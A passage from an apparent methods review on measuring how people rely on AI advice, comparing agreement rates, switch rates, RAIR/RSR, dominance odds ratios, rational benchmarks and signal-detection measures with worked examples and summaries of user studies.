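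Two further experiments varied how well the model performed in the first half. In one, with 757 people, stated accuracy still affected both measures after a perfect first half, but had no detectable effect after the model had been right only 55% of the time. In the other, with 1,042 people, the model was right 55%, 80% or 100% of the time in the first half, and everyone then saw the same predictions. Observed accuracy affected both measures, but the evidence was much stronger for switching. Among people who had read that the model was 50% accurate, chance alone would produce differences as large as those observed about 3 times in 100 for agreement and less than once in 100 million for the switch rate.

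Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, called the switch rate "a stricter measure of trust" because it counts only deliberate changes. Their 72 participants predicted whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. The program automatically submitted any prediction that matched the AI's, and participants chose between the two predictions when they differed.

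In half of the conditions, participants never saw the AI's prediction and only decided whether to hand the case to the AI. For those conditions, the researchers divided by all trials, so their "switch percentage" refers to two different quantities.

The choice of measure affected one of their conclusions. They compared three groups of nine people, who saw the AI's prediction alone, with a confidence score or with an explanation. Switch rates differed reliably between the groups and were highest among people who saw confidence scores. Agreement rates followed a similar but weaker pattern that chance could easily explain. The groups were too small for either result to settle much.

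Confidence scores did not make people's final predictions more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people rarely disagreed with the AI when it was confident, so they had few chances to benefit from following it. When the AI was unsure, people also found the cases hard and had no better answer. The researchers had deliberately included many uncertain cases, which lowered the AI's accuracy from 84% on ordinary test data to 75%. This probably also produced more disagreements than everyday use would, so neither the agreement rate nor the switch rate necessarily applies to ordinary work.

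### People who misjudge their own score

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) used both measures to study whether people who overrate their own performance rely less on an AI. The 249 participants answered two batches of six logic questions, each with four options. After answering each question, they saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The AI was right on four questions in each batch. The average agreement rate was 66.5% and the average switch rate was 45.3%.

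After each batch, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right. The researchers used the first batch to divide them into three groups:

| Participants' estimate of their own score | Agreement rate | Switch rate | Final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Accurate | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Too high | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.45 |

People who overestimated their score agreed with the AI and switched to its answers less often. He and colleagues conclude that overestimating one's performance leads to under-reliance. But rejecting the AI's advice could also have led to the overestimates. The AI was right on two thirds of the questions, so people who rejected its advice tended to score lower, which made their estimates more likely to be too high.

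The other two groups resemble A and B. Agreement and switch rates were almost the same in both groups, but people who underestimated themselves got 72% of the answers right, compared with 61% for people whose estimates were accurate.

The small batches also make individual switch rates unreliable. The average rates imply an overlap of about 39%, which leaves a typical person with three or four disagreements per batch. A single decision can change that person's switch rate by 25 percentage points or more. Averaging over many people reduces this noise, but describing individuals requires many more questions.

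### When several AI advisors agree or disagree

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave participants one, three or five AI advisors. In the main experiment, 260 people in Japan each judged 50 cases in one of three tasks. They predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want a second date. The advisors were simple statistical models called decision trees, each right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases, and a language model put their reasons into words. When the advisors disagreed, the researchers counted siding with the majority as following the AI.

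In the table, each cell gives the agreement rate followed by the switch rate:

| Advisors' opinions | Income | Reoffending | Second date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, unanimous | 0.97 / 0.84 | 0.91 / 0.56 | 0.93 / 0.63 |
| Three, split 2 to 1 | 0.73 / 0.44 | 0.70 / 0.28 | 0.67 / 0.35 |
| Five, unanimous | 0.99 / 0.88 | 0.94 / 0.67 | 0.94 / 0.65 |
| Five, split 4 to 1 | 0.90 / 0.74 | 0.85 / 0.38 | 0.79 / 0.42 |
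| Five, split 3 to 2 | 0.53 / 0.30 | 0.67 / 0.21 | 0.61 / 0.28 |

When three advisors all gave the same answer, people who had first answered differently switched to it 56 to 84% of the time. When one of the three dissented, people switched 28 to 44% of the time. A single dissenter among five advisors also clearly reduced switching on the reoffending and dating tasks, but on the income task the drop from 88% to 74% could be due to chance.

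Tsuchiya and Baba interpret this as pressure to conform, which a single dissenting advisor relieves. The experiment only partly supports that interpretation, because the researchers did not control when the advisors agreed. Advisors tend to be unanimous on clear cases, which people also find easier. The rates for three advisors imply that people's own answers overlapped with the advice on roughly 80% of unanimous cases and 50 to 60% of split ones, so much of the higher agreement would have occurred without advice. Some of the extra switching may also come from people who had misread a clear case and noticed their mistake on a second look. To isolate the effect of dissent, researchers could show the same case to different people and randomly vary whether one advisor dissents.

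The number of advisors made little difference to switching overall. On the reoffending task, the agreement rate rose from 0.80 with one advisor to 0.85 with five, while the switch rate rose from 0.33 to 0.40, a change small enough to be due to chance. The researchers concluded that people did not rely on the larger panel more. Part of the rise in agreement may be overlap, because the majority of five imperfect advisors is usually right more often than a single advisor and so matches people's own answers more often. But each group had fewer than 30 people, and the switch rate varied so much between individuals that the experiment could have missed a real increase. The agreement rate, which uses all 50 trials, was the steadier measure here.

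### Changes of mind without advice

People sometimes change an answer because someone asks them again. They may reread the question, notice a detail they had missed or guess differently. If a task has only two options and a person's first answer differs from the aid's, any change counts as a switch to the aid's answer.

Researchers can measure these spontaneous changes with a re-ask control, a group that answers each question twice and never sees advice. They compare this group's initial answers with the aid's to find the trials on which the two differ. Suppose people with the same initial answers as A change 4 of those 34 answers when asked again. Then about 4 of A's 17 switches would probably have happened without the advice, so the advice accounts for a switch rate of 13 / 34 = 38%, not 17 / 34 = 50%.

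The control must use those 34 trials rather than all 100, because people are more likely to change their minds on hard questions, and disagreements occur mostly on hard questions. Researchers also cannot estimate spontaneous changes from the trials on which the aid confirmed the initial answer, because confirmation may stop people from reconsidering. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, participants could not change a confirmed answer.

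Every group in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment received advice, so the switch rates include an unknown number of changes that participants would have made without it. Participants also had to identify which details of the case each advisor had emphasised, which gave them a reason to reread the case.

A re-ask control requires an initial answer, which often doesn't exist outside the laboratory. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students' conversations with ChatGPT, calls for ways to assess reliance that do not depend on unobservable initial decisions.

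### More than two options

In the logic task with four options, someone might first choose A, see the AI recommend B and settle on C. He et al. count only changes to the AI's answer as switches but divide by all initial disagreements. A person who moves to C therefore counts the same as one who stays with A, even though the advice may have made the first person doubt A.

Suppose a person disagrees with the aid on 20 trials, keeps their initial answer on 8, adopts the aid's answer on 8 and chooses a third answer on 4. The switch rate is 8 / 20 = 40%. Leaving out the 4 trials with third answers raises it to 8 / 16 = 50%, and counting every change as a switch raises it to 12 / 20 = 60%. Reporting all three shares (40% kept, 40% adopted, 20% chose a third answer) avoids the ambiguity. A re-ask control, in which people answer again without seeing advice, would show how often they move to each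 kind of answer without it.

More answer options also reduce overlap, because two wrong answers can differ. People who received advice from a single AI on the dating task, which had two options, had a switch rate of 0.43 and an agreement rate of 0.82. On the logic task, which had four options and harder questions, the switch rate was almost the same at 0.45, but the agreement rate was only 0.67. Comparing agreement rates alone would suggest that people relied on the aid much more when predicting second dates.

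### Changes in confidence

A person may be 90% sure that a review is fake, then only 55% sure after the aid calls it genuine. They have moved a long way toward the advice, but both measures record no reliance because their final answer is still "fake". If they had started at 55% and dropped to 45%, the same measures would record a full switch, even though their confidence changed much less.

Tsuchiya and Baba asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 6 before and after the advice. On the income task, average confidence rose from 3.90 to 4.41 when the three advisors were unanimous and fell from 3.47 to 3.26 when the panel was split. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. Most people already agreed with a unanimous panel, so much of the rise probably came from advice that confirmed their answer. The switch rate leaves out trials where the person already agreed with the advice, and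 the agreement rate counts them the same whether or not confidence changes.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw its explanation. The AI's answer raised their accuracy to 49.8%. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate.

Researchers can record such changes by asking for a probability instead of a choice. If the aid also gives a probability, they can calculate the weight of advice as they would for any other number. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a review is fake, sees an aid put the chance at 20%, and drops to 55%. They have moved 35 of the 70 percentage points between their first answer and the aid's, so the weight is 0.5. If the aid names only an option, researchers can still report the change in probability beside the switch rate, separately for advice that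 confirmed the initial answer and advice that contradicted it.

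## Was each act of reliance appropriate?

Participants A and B have the same agreement and switch rates, but B ends with more right answers. To tell them apart, researchers have to compare the initial answer, the advice and the final answer with the ground truth on every trial.

Researchers sort the eight possible patterns in three main ways, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional, appropriateness and dominance views. The traditional view uses only the advice and the final answer. The appropriateness view, from Schemmer and colleagues, adds the initial answer and scores only trials where the person and the aid disagreed. The dominance view, which Cabitza and colleagues proposed in 2023, labels each pattern by whether the outcome was beneficial or detrimental.

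| Initial answer, advice, final answer | By the final answer alone | By relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance | By technology dominance | A's trials | B's trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial reliance | 58 | 58 |
| Right, right, wrong | Under-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 | 0 |
| Right, wrong, right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 6 | 9 |
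| Right, wrong, wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 6 | 3 |
| Wrong, right, right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 11 | 14 |
| Wrong, right, wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 11 | 8 |
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | Over-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental reliance | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong, wrong, right | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 | 0 |

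In the dominance column, "over-reliance" has a different meaning. It covers every case in which someone replaces their own answer with the aid's, so a person who swaps a wrong answer for a right one shows "beneficial over-reliance".

### Scoring by the final answer

Under the traditional view, a person over-relies whenever their final answer matches a wrong output, and under-relies whenever their final answer is wrong although the aid was right. The invented aid is wrong on 20 trials and right on 80. A over-relies on 14 of the 20 (70%) and B on 11 (55%). A under-relies on 11 of the 80 (14%) and B on 8 (10%), so B does better on both measures.

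But on 8 of the 20 trials, A and B had already made the same mistake as the aid before they saw its output. If they had ignored the aid, they would still have scored 40% for over-reliance.

The method is popular partly because it needs no initial answer, so researchers can use it when people see the advice together with the task. Counting only easy trials can also lower the share of mistakes that people would have made anyway, since someone who gets an easy trial wrong after wrong advice would probably have got it right alone. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the United States Military Academy with members of the public on identification tasks. It measures automation bias as following the AI's wrong recommendation on easy trials, and estimates the probability at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. These figures may not apply to hard trials, where people have more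 reason to consult an aid.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues use the initial answer to calculate two scores:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = trials where the person drops a wrong answer for right advice / all trials where the person was first wrong and the aid right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = trials where the person keeps a right answer against wrong advice / all trials where the person was first right and the aid wrong

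| | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|
| A | 11 / 22 = 0.50 | 6 / 12 = 0.50 |
| B | 14 / 22 = 0.64 | 9 / 12 = 0.75 |

The two scores have to be read together, because someone who always follows the aid has a perfect RAIR of 1 but an RSR of 0, and someone who never follows it has an RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1. To see how well a person tells right advice from wrong, compare how often they switch when the aid is right (the RAIR) with how often they switch when it is wrong (1 − RSR). B switches to right advice 64% of the time and to wrong advice 25% of the time. A switches half the time in both cases, the same rate expected from tossing a coin.

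The scores also help to show whether a person beats the aid. Compared with following the aid every time, a person gains a right answer whenever they rightly keep their own and loses one whenever they wrongly keep it. If they never change an answer that the aid confirms, they do better than the aid when

RSR × trials where the person was first right and the aid wrong > (1 − RAIR) × trials where the person was first wrong and the aid right

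Compared with the aid's 80 correct answers, A gains 6 and loses 11, for a total of 75, while B gains 9 and loses 8, for a total of 81. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person with the aid outperforms both the person alone and the aid alone. B passes this test by one answer, and A fails. The result depends on the number of trials of each kind as well as on RAIR and RSR, so a person with B's scores could fail with a different aid.

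### What the unscored trials could show

For A and B, the two scores leave out 66 of the 100 trials, because on those the aid confirmed the initial answer. This avoids penalizing them for 8 mistakes they had made alone, but it also leaves out any harm that confirmation does. Suppose A would have corrected 2 of those 8 mistakes on a second look if the aid had not endorsed them. A then has two fewer right answers because of the aid, yet A's RSR is still 0.50. A re-ask control could detect this loss.

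If someone corrects a mistake that the aid has just confirmed, Schemmer and colleagues regard the correction as collaboration. It matters for how well people and AI perform together, but their scores do not include it.

The scores also miss some disagreements when a task has more than two options. A doctor may replace one wrong diagnosis with another that the aid suggests. The doctor has followed bad advice, but the trial counts toward neither score, because RAIR requires the aid to be right and RSR requires the doctor to have been right at first.

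### Technology dominance

Cabitza and colleagues calculate two odds ratios from the same disagreements. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) restate the formulas in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*. Among all trials with the aid, the odds of an outcome are the number of trials on which it occurred divided by the number on which it did not.

detrimental algorithmic aversion = odds of wrongly keeping one's own answer / odds of rightly switching

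automation bias = odds of wrongly switching / odds of rightly keeping one's own answer

B wrongly kept an answer on 8 trials and rightly switched on 14, so B's aversion score is (8/92) / (14/86) = 0.53. B wrongly switched on 3 trials and rightly kept an answer on 9, so B's automation bias score is (3/97) / (9/91) = 0.31. Values below 1 mean the good outcome was more common than the bad one. A's scores are both exactly 1.

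Casolin and colleagues argue that these ratios measure the same effects as RAIR and RSR, but prefer RAIR and RSR because they are easier to calculate and interpret. The two pairs always indicate the same direction, since aversion is below 1 exactly when RAIR is above 0.5, and automation bias is below 1 exactly when RSR is above 0.5. But they can differ in size, because the odds ratios also depend on the total number of trials. If B had made the same 34 decisions on disagreements in a session of 50 trials instead of 100, RAIR and RSR would not change, but the odds ratios would fall to 0.49 and 0.29. Two studies of different lengths can therefore report different dominance for people who respond to advice in the same way.

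Cabitza's group has continued to develop measures of influence. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) proposes several that go beyond agreement with the AI. In that paper, the AI most influenced decisions about X-rays, while people making decisions about MRI scans were strongly biased toward their own first answers.

### Accuracy on disagreement trials

Some researchers prefer a single number, the share of disagreement trials on which the final answer is right. A gets 17 of 34 right (50%) and B gets 23 of 34 (68%). On a two-option task, this share equals the average of RAIR and RSR, weighted by the number of trials used to calculate each.

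The weighting makes the score hard to judge without a comparison. The aid was right on 22 of the 34 disagreements, so someone who always followed it would score 65%, and someone who never did would score 35%. If a paper reports only B's 68%, readers can't tell that it is just three points higher than the score for always following the aid.

### Which measures do studies use?

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice, most of them published between 2023 and 2025. Ten took the traditional view, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used dominance. Besides the agreement and switch rates, the most common measures based on behaviour were:

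| Measure | Studies out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final answers | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Accuracy on disagreement trials | 5 |

These counts probably make RAIR and RSR look more common than they are in the field, because the review left out experiments that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. It kept 22 studies from 729 search results.

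Five of the 13 studies that measured over-reliance did not report a matching score for under-reliance. Leaving it out can make a harmful change look like a success. If a warning led A to reject all advice that contradicted A's initial answer, A would no longer give up right answers for wrong advice, but would also lose the 11 right answers that came from switching and end with 70 right instead of 75.

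### Different denominators for overreliance

Two papers can both report an "overreliance rate" and have calculated different things. At least four versions are possible with A's trials:

| What the researcher counts | What the researcher divides by | A's overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that match a wrong output | All trials where the aid was wrong | 14 / 20 = 70% |
| Right answers dropped for wrong advice | Trials where the person was first right and the aid wrong | 6 / 12 = 50% |
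| Right answers dropped for wrong advice | All disagreement trials | 6 / 34 = 18% |
| Final answers that match a wrong output | All trials | 14 / 100 = 14% |

The second version is 1 − RSR. Schemmer and colleagues note that Buçinca and colleagues had already measured over-reliance this way in 2021, though without a score for under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis give the third version as the definition in their review, but it cannot describe all 13 studies they list under over-reliance. Two of those studies showed people the advice together with the task, so there were no initial answers from which to identify disagreements.

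The third version can also change while the person's response to wrong advice stays the same. Suppose the aid improves and is now right on the 8 trials where it used to share A's mistake. A and the aid then disagree on 42 trials instead of 34. If wrong advice still leads A to abandon 6 of 12 right answers, the rate falls from 18% to 14%. The fourth version depends heavily on how often the aid errs, because a person can follow wrong advice only when the aid gives it.

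The first two versions have steadier denominators, but they measure different things. A hospital that wants to know how often an aid's mistakes reach patients needs the first, because a mistake that the doctor had also made still reaches the patient. The hospital needs the second to find out how often the aid leads doctors to abandon a correct diagnosis.

### Explanations for hotel reviews

Schemmer and colleagues used their two scores to test whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad. The aid was a statistical classifier that labeled hotel reviews "fake" or "genuine" and was right about 86% of the time. Each participant judged 16 reviews, chosen so that the aid was right on 8 and wrong on 8. One group of 100 people saw the aid's verdict without an explanation. The other group, 99 people after one exclusion, also saw the words in the review highlighted according to how strongly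 each had pushed the classifier toward either verdict. Participants earned 12 cents for each right answer and received no feedback during the 16 reviews.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Initial answers that were right | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Final answers that were right | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Explanations raised RAIR by about 9 percentage points, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05), while RSR barely changed. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that explanations reduced under-reliance and did not simply make people follow the aid more often, which would have lowered RSR.

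The data only weakly support the second conclusion. The reported test implies that RSR could have dropped by as much as 10 points, which would match the rise in RAIR, so the experiment cannot rule out that the highlighted words just made people more willing to switch.

Schemmer and colleagues also take the high RSR in the first group as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but comparing the two scores suggests otherwise. Without explanations, people switched to the aid's answer 30% of the time when it was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. They kept most of their right answers because they kept most of their answers, right or wrong. With explanations, the figures were 39% and 31%, so people may have distinguished right advice from wrong, but only slightly.

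People who gave the aid higher trust ratings switched to its advice more often, both when the advice was correct (a higher RAIR) and when it was wrong (a lower RSR). The explanations had no detectable effect on trust.

Casolin and colleagues did not reproduce the benefit of explanations. Their 274 participants identified the bird species in 12 photographs with an aid that was right on 7. Those who saw only the aid's answer had an average RAIR of 41% and an RSR of 89%. Those who also saw highlighting on the parts of the photograph that had influenced the aid had a RAIR of 33% and an RSR of 84%. A third group saw similar photographs from the aid's training data, and a fourth saw those photographs with highlighting. RAIR was 49% and 50% in these groups, but RSR was lower, at 79% and 73%. The researchers conclude that explanations containing examples increased reliance on wrong advice.

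### Separate verdicts on used cars

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people rely on an AI more appropriately if they can see the separate judgements behind its advice. The 240 participants had experience of buying or evaluating used cars. Each looked at 16 listings with photographs and technical details, and decided whether each asking price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had established the right answers.

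The advice came from GPT-5.1, a language model that judged each listing once from the photographs, once from the technical details and once from both. All participants saw the combined verdict. Half also saw the other two verdicts, and half of each group saw written explanations. The researchers chose listings so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time, both when the other two verdicts agreed and when they disagreed.

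Participants saw the advice before they gave any answer, so the researchers couldn't calculate RAIR or RSR. They scored the final answers separately for right and wrong advice:

| | Combined verdict only | All three verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was right | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Overrode the advice when it was wrong | 41.9% | 35.8% |

The levels include an unknown amount of overlap. The differences between the columns are more informative because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, so overlap should be about the same in each group. Showing all three verdicts made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

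Overall accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points, which chance could explain. Final accuracy alone would not show that people gained 4.9 points on the 75% of trials where the AI was right and lost 6.1 points on the 25% where it was wrong. Even if the overall gain was real, it depended on how often the AI was right. With an aid that was right on fewer than about 55% of trials, the same changes in behaviour would have made people less accurate.

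Showing participants the separate verdicts based on a listing's photographs and its technical details had almost no effect when the verdicts conflicted. When they agreed, showing them raised the share of right advice that participants followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but cut the share of wrong advice that they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. Agreement was no evidence that the advice was right, since the AI was equally accurate when the verdicts conflicted, but participants had no feedback from which to learn this.

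Explanations also increased the share of right advice that people followed, from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. The pattern in the hotel reviews was similar. But Mishra and colleagues found no reliable difference between the effects on right and wrong advice, so they do not conclude that explanations helped people recognise errors. Even the group that saw everything was right on only 66.9% of listings, so its members would have done better to accept every combined verdict.

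### Too few trials to score a person

RAIR and RSR divide the trials into small groups. A completed 100 trials, but A's RSR is based on only 12 of them. B scored better than A on both measures, but chance could easily produce gaps this large between two people with the same tendencies.

Most experiments have far fewer trials. In the study of bird photographs, people's initial answers were right about 60% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated to the aid's, a typical person had about three trials that counted toward RAIR and three that counted toward RSR, so one decision could move either score by about 33 points. The standard deviation of RAIR, which measures how widely people's scores spread around the average, was between 30 and 37 points in the four groups. With three trials each, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of nearly 30 points even if everyone were equally likely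 to switch. Most of the variation in people's scores may therefore be due to chance.

Researchers also have to decide how to combine results across participants. Casolin and colleagues give an example with two people. One is initially wrong on one trial and rejects the correct advice, and the other is initially wrong on two trials and accepts the correct advice both times. Pooling the trials gives a RAIR of 0.67. Averaging the two people's scores of 0 and 1, which is the method Casolin and colleagues chose, gives 0.50. Pooling gives more weight to people who make more initial mistakes, while averaging gives a score based on one trial as much weight as a score based on ten.

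Someone who was right on every trial where the aid was right has no trials from which to calculate RAIR, so the formula gives 0/0 and they get no score. With seven trials where the aid was right, nearly half of experts who are right 90% of the time would have no score. Leaving them out would remove the most skilled participants from the average.

Casolin and colleagues instead set undefined scores to 50%, on the grounds that this represents neither appropriate nor inappropriate reliance. But in a group whose average is 89%, this treats a person who never had the chance to resist wrong advice as much worse than average at resisting it. Reporting how many people lack a score, and the average with and without them, would show whether the choice matters.

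### Right answers by luck

All three ways of sorting the patterns classify an act of reliance by its outcome, so a lucky choice can count as appropriate. The hotel reviews are an extreme case, because people's initial answers were right only about 55% of the time on a task with two options. Suppose people either know the answer or guess at random. They would then know the answer for 10% of the reviews and guess on the other 90%, getting half of those right, so about four in five of their correct initial answers would be lucky guesses. When someone keeps such a guess against wrong advice, the researchers record correct self-reliance, although the person had no better reason to reject the advice than when a guess was wrong.

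Luck can also give low scores to people who make sensible choices. If nothing about A's trials indicates which of the aid's outputs are wrong, A's best policy is to follow the aid every time. This would raise A's right answers from 75 to 80 but lower A's RSR from 0.50 to 0, the worst possible score. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that random errors make perfect scores impossible, and they designed their measures for aids whose errors follow a pattern people can learn.

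More trials make the scores more precise but do not remove this problem, because a person who follows a better aid's random errors will have a low RSR however long the session lasts. The problem affects comparisons between groups less. If researchers assign people at random and give both groups the same cases and advice, lucky guesses should be about equally common in each group, so a difference in RSR can still show that an explanation or a warning changed what people did. To determine whether either group relied on the aid too much, researchers would have to judge each person's choices by the information that person had at the time.

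## How much reliance would be best?

RAIR and RSR score people's decisions against the correct answers, which those people did not have when they decided. Some researchers therefore judge reliance against what a rational person could have done with the same information.

### Grading by outcome and grading by strategy

*In Search of Verifiability*, by Fok and Weld, uses the term "outcome-graded reliance" for the usual practice of judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right. Fok and Weld prefer "strategy-graded reliance", under which people should accept advice whenever they have reason to expect the aid to do better than they would.

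Fok and Weld object that grading reliance by outcome can lead to opposite grades for identical decisions. Suppose two loan applications contain the same details, an AI predicts that both borrowers will repay, and a loan officer accepts both predictions. If one borrower repays and the other defaults, the officer is graded as having relied on the AI appropriately once and inappropriately once, although nobody could have told the applications apart.

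Outcome grading also counts it as a mistake to follow a far more accurate aid on the rare occasions when the aid is wrong, as in the earlier example of automation that is right 99% of the time.

Strategy grading avoids both problems, but its results depend on which information the person should have used. If the person should have used only the aid's past record, the best strategy is to follow whichever of the two is more accurate every time, so together they can never beat the more accurate one alone. They can do better if the person also considers the details of each case. Fok and Weld mention photographers who usually leave their camera on automatic exposure but override it for snowy landscapes, where they know it errs. The content of the advice can also help the person decide when to rely on it. If an aid rarely raises a false alarm but sometimes misses a problem, it makes sense to accept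 its positive findings and recheck its negative ones.

Neither way of grading measures how well people perform. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that labels images correctly only 10% of the time, but whose explanations let anyone see when it is right. Two people use it, Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, and Blake, who is 50% accurate alone. Both accept the AI's label when it is right and otherwise choose their own, so Avery ends at 82% and Blake at 55%. Fok and Weld use the example to criticize outcome grading, which gives both people a nearly perfect score. Strategy grading would too, because both follow the best available strategy.

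### A rational decision-maker on the shared data

Guo and colleagues turned the idea of grading by strategy into a calculation. It needs some information that a person could use to tell good advice from bad, which the invented data on A and B have lacked so far. Suppose the 100 trials are hotel reviews and the aid tends to misjudge very short ones. Ten of the 34 disagreements are about short reviews:

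| Disagreement trials | Number | Aid right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short review | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Longer review | 24 | 20 | 4 |

Guo and colleagues compare real people with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's initial answer and the aid's advice, and must choose either that answer or the advice. This decision-maker knows how often the person and the aid are each right in every situation, but not which is right on a particular trial.

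They start with two scores. The *rational baseline* is the best score possible from either always keeping the initial answer or always following the aid. These policies give 70 and 80 right answers, so the baseline is 80. The *rational benchmark* is the best score possible using all the information. Here the best policy is to keep the initial answer on short reviews and switch to the aid's answer on longer ones, which gives 58 + 8 + 20 = 86 right answers.

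The best policy also defines the right amount of reliance. Guo and colleagues call a person's switch rate their *reliance level*. The best policy switches on 24 of 34 disagreements, or 71%. A and B switch on 50%, so both under-rely on the aid. Scoring by the final answer alone made A seem to over-rely, because A ended up with the aid's answer on 70% of the trials where that answer was wrong.

The gap between 50% and 71% doesn't show how much harm under-reliance does. If the aid and the person were each right on half the disagreements, and nothing indicated which half, every level of reliance would give the same average score. Guo and colleagues therefore measure the harm in points lost, and separate the points lost by switching too often or too rarely from those lost by switching on the wrong trials.

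To do this they calculate a third score, the best that a rational decision-maker could achieve at the person's own reliance level. A and B each switch 17 times. With only 17 switches, the rational decision-maker would use them all on longer reviews, where the aid is right 20 times out of 24, and keep the other 7 initial answers there. The expected score is

58 + 8 + 17 × 20/24 + 7 × 4/24 = 81.3

The *reliance loss* is the distance from the benchmark to this score, and the *discrimination loss* is the distance from this score to the person's actual score:

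| | Score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 86 − 81.3 = 4.7 | 81.3 − 75 = 6.3 |
| B | 81 | 86 − 81.3 = 4.7 | 81.3 − 81 = 0.3 |

B made 14 good switches and 3 bad ones. Someone who ignored the advice on short reviews and switched on 17 of the longer ones at random would average 14.2 good switches and 2.8 bad ones. B therefore seems to know that the aid is weak on short reviews and to follow it too rarely on longer ones. A's switches are no better than chance. B mainly needs encouragement to follow the aid on longer reviews, while A also needs to learn that it is weak on short ones.

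Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline, which is 86 − 80 = 6 points here. The reliance loss is then 0.78 for both participants, and the discrimination loss is 1.06 for A and 0.06 for B. This division puts experiments with different payoffs on one scale, but it makes losses look very large when the benchmark is barely above the baseline. If length had been a weaker clue and the difference had been 1 point, a 3-point loss would count as 3 instead of 0.5.

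The difference is small when the aid has little information that the person lacks. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a rational person gains from an AI exactly what its information adds to their own, so overlap between what each of them knows always reduces the gain.

A person can have a low discrimination loss without being able to tell good advice from bad. Someone who follows the aid on all 34 disagreements has a discrimination loss of zero, because there is only one way to switch every time. Their entire 6-point shortfall counts as reliance loss. Someone who never switches also has a discrimination loss of zero, and their entire 16-point shortfall counts as reliance loss.

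Average reliance levels can also be misleading. If one person switches 14 times and another 34, their average is 24, the ideal number, but even with perfect discrimination the first would lose 6.7 points and the second 6. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate the limited benchmark separately for each participant. They rank the participant's trials by how much better the aid is likely to do, then have the rational decision-maker switch as many times as the participant did, starting from the top of the list.

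### Sensitivity and willingness to switch

Signal detection theory also separates how well people distinguish good advice from bad and how readily they follow it, but doesn't require researchers to identify clues such as short reviews. Psychologists developed it for tasks in which people decide whether a faint signal is present. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied it to people who watch for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) adapted it to advice. They count a switch to correct advice as a hit and a switch to wrong advice as a false alarm. Because they calculate both rates from disagreement trials only, the hit rate is the RAIR and the false alarm rate is 1 − RSR.

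The theory assumes that each piece of contrary advice gives the person some impression of how plausible it is. Right advice tends to seem more plausible than wrong advice, but the two overlap. The person switches whenever the impression is stronger than some threshold. If the impressions for right and wrong advice form two bell curves of equal width, the hit rate and the false alarm rate are enough to calculate two quantities:

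sensitivity (d′) = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

bias (c) = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so a rate of 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves. A sensitivity of 0 means the person can't tell right advice from wrong. A positive bias means they are reluctant to switch, and a negative bias means they switch readily.

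| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11/22 = 0.50 | 6/12 = 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 14/22 = 0.64 | 3/12 = 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.16 |

Bias alone does not show whether someone relies too much or too little, because the best bias depends on how accurate the person and the aid are. A neutral bias is best when they are equally accurate. When the aid is more accurate, as it is here, people should switch to its answer more readily. Some researchers may instead treat a wrong output as the signal, so that overruling it counts as a hit. This reverses the sign of the bias but leaves the sensitivity unchanged.

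*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) uses a simpler measure, the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate. A scores 1, which means no discrimination between right and wrong advice, and B scores 2.5. But someone who switches to right advice 4% of the time and to wrong advice 1% of the time scores 4, although they hardly ever benefit from the aid.

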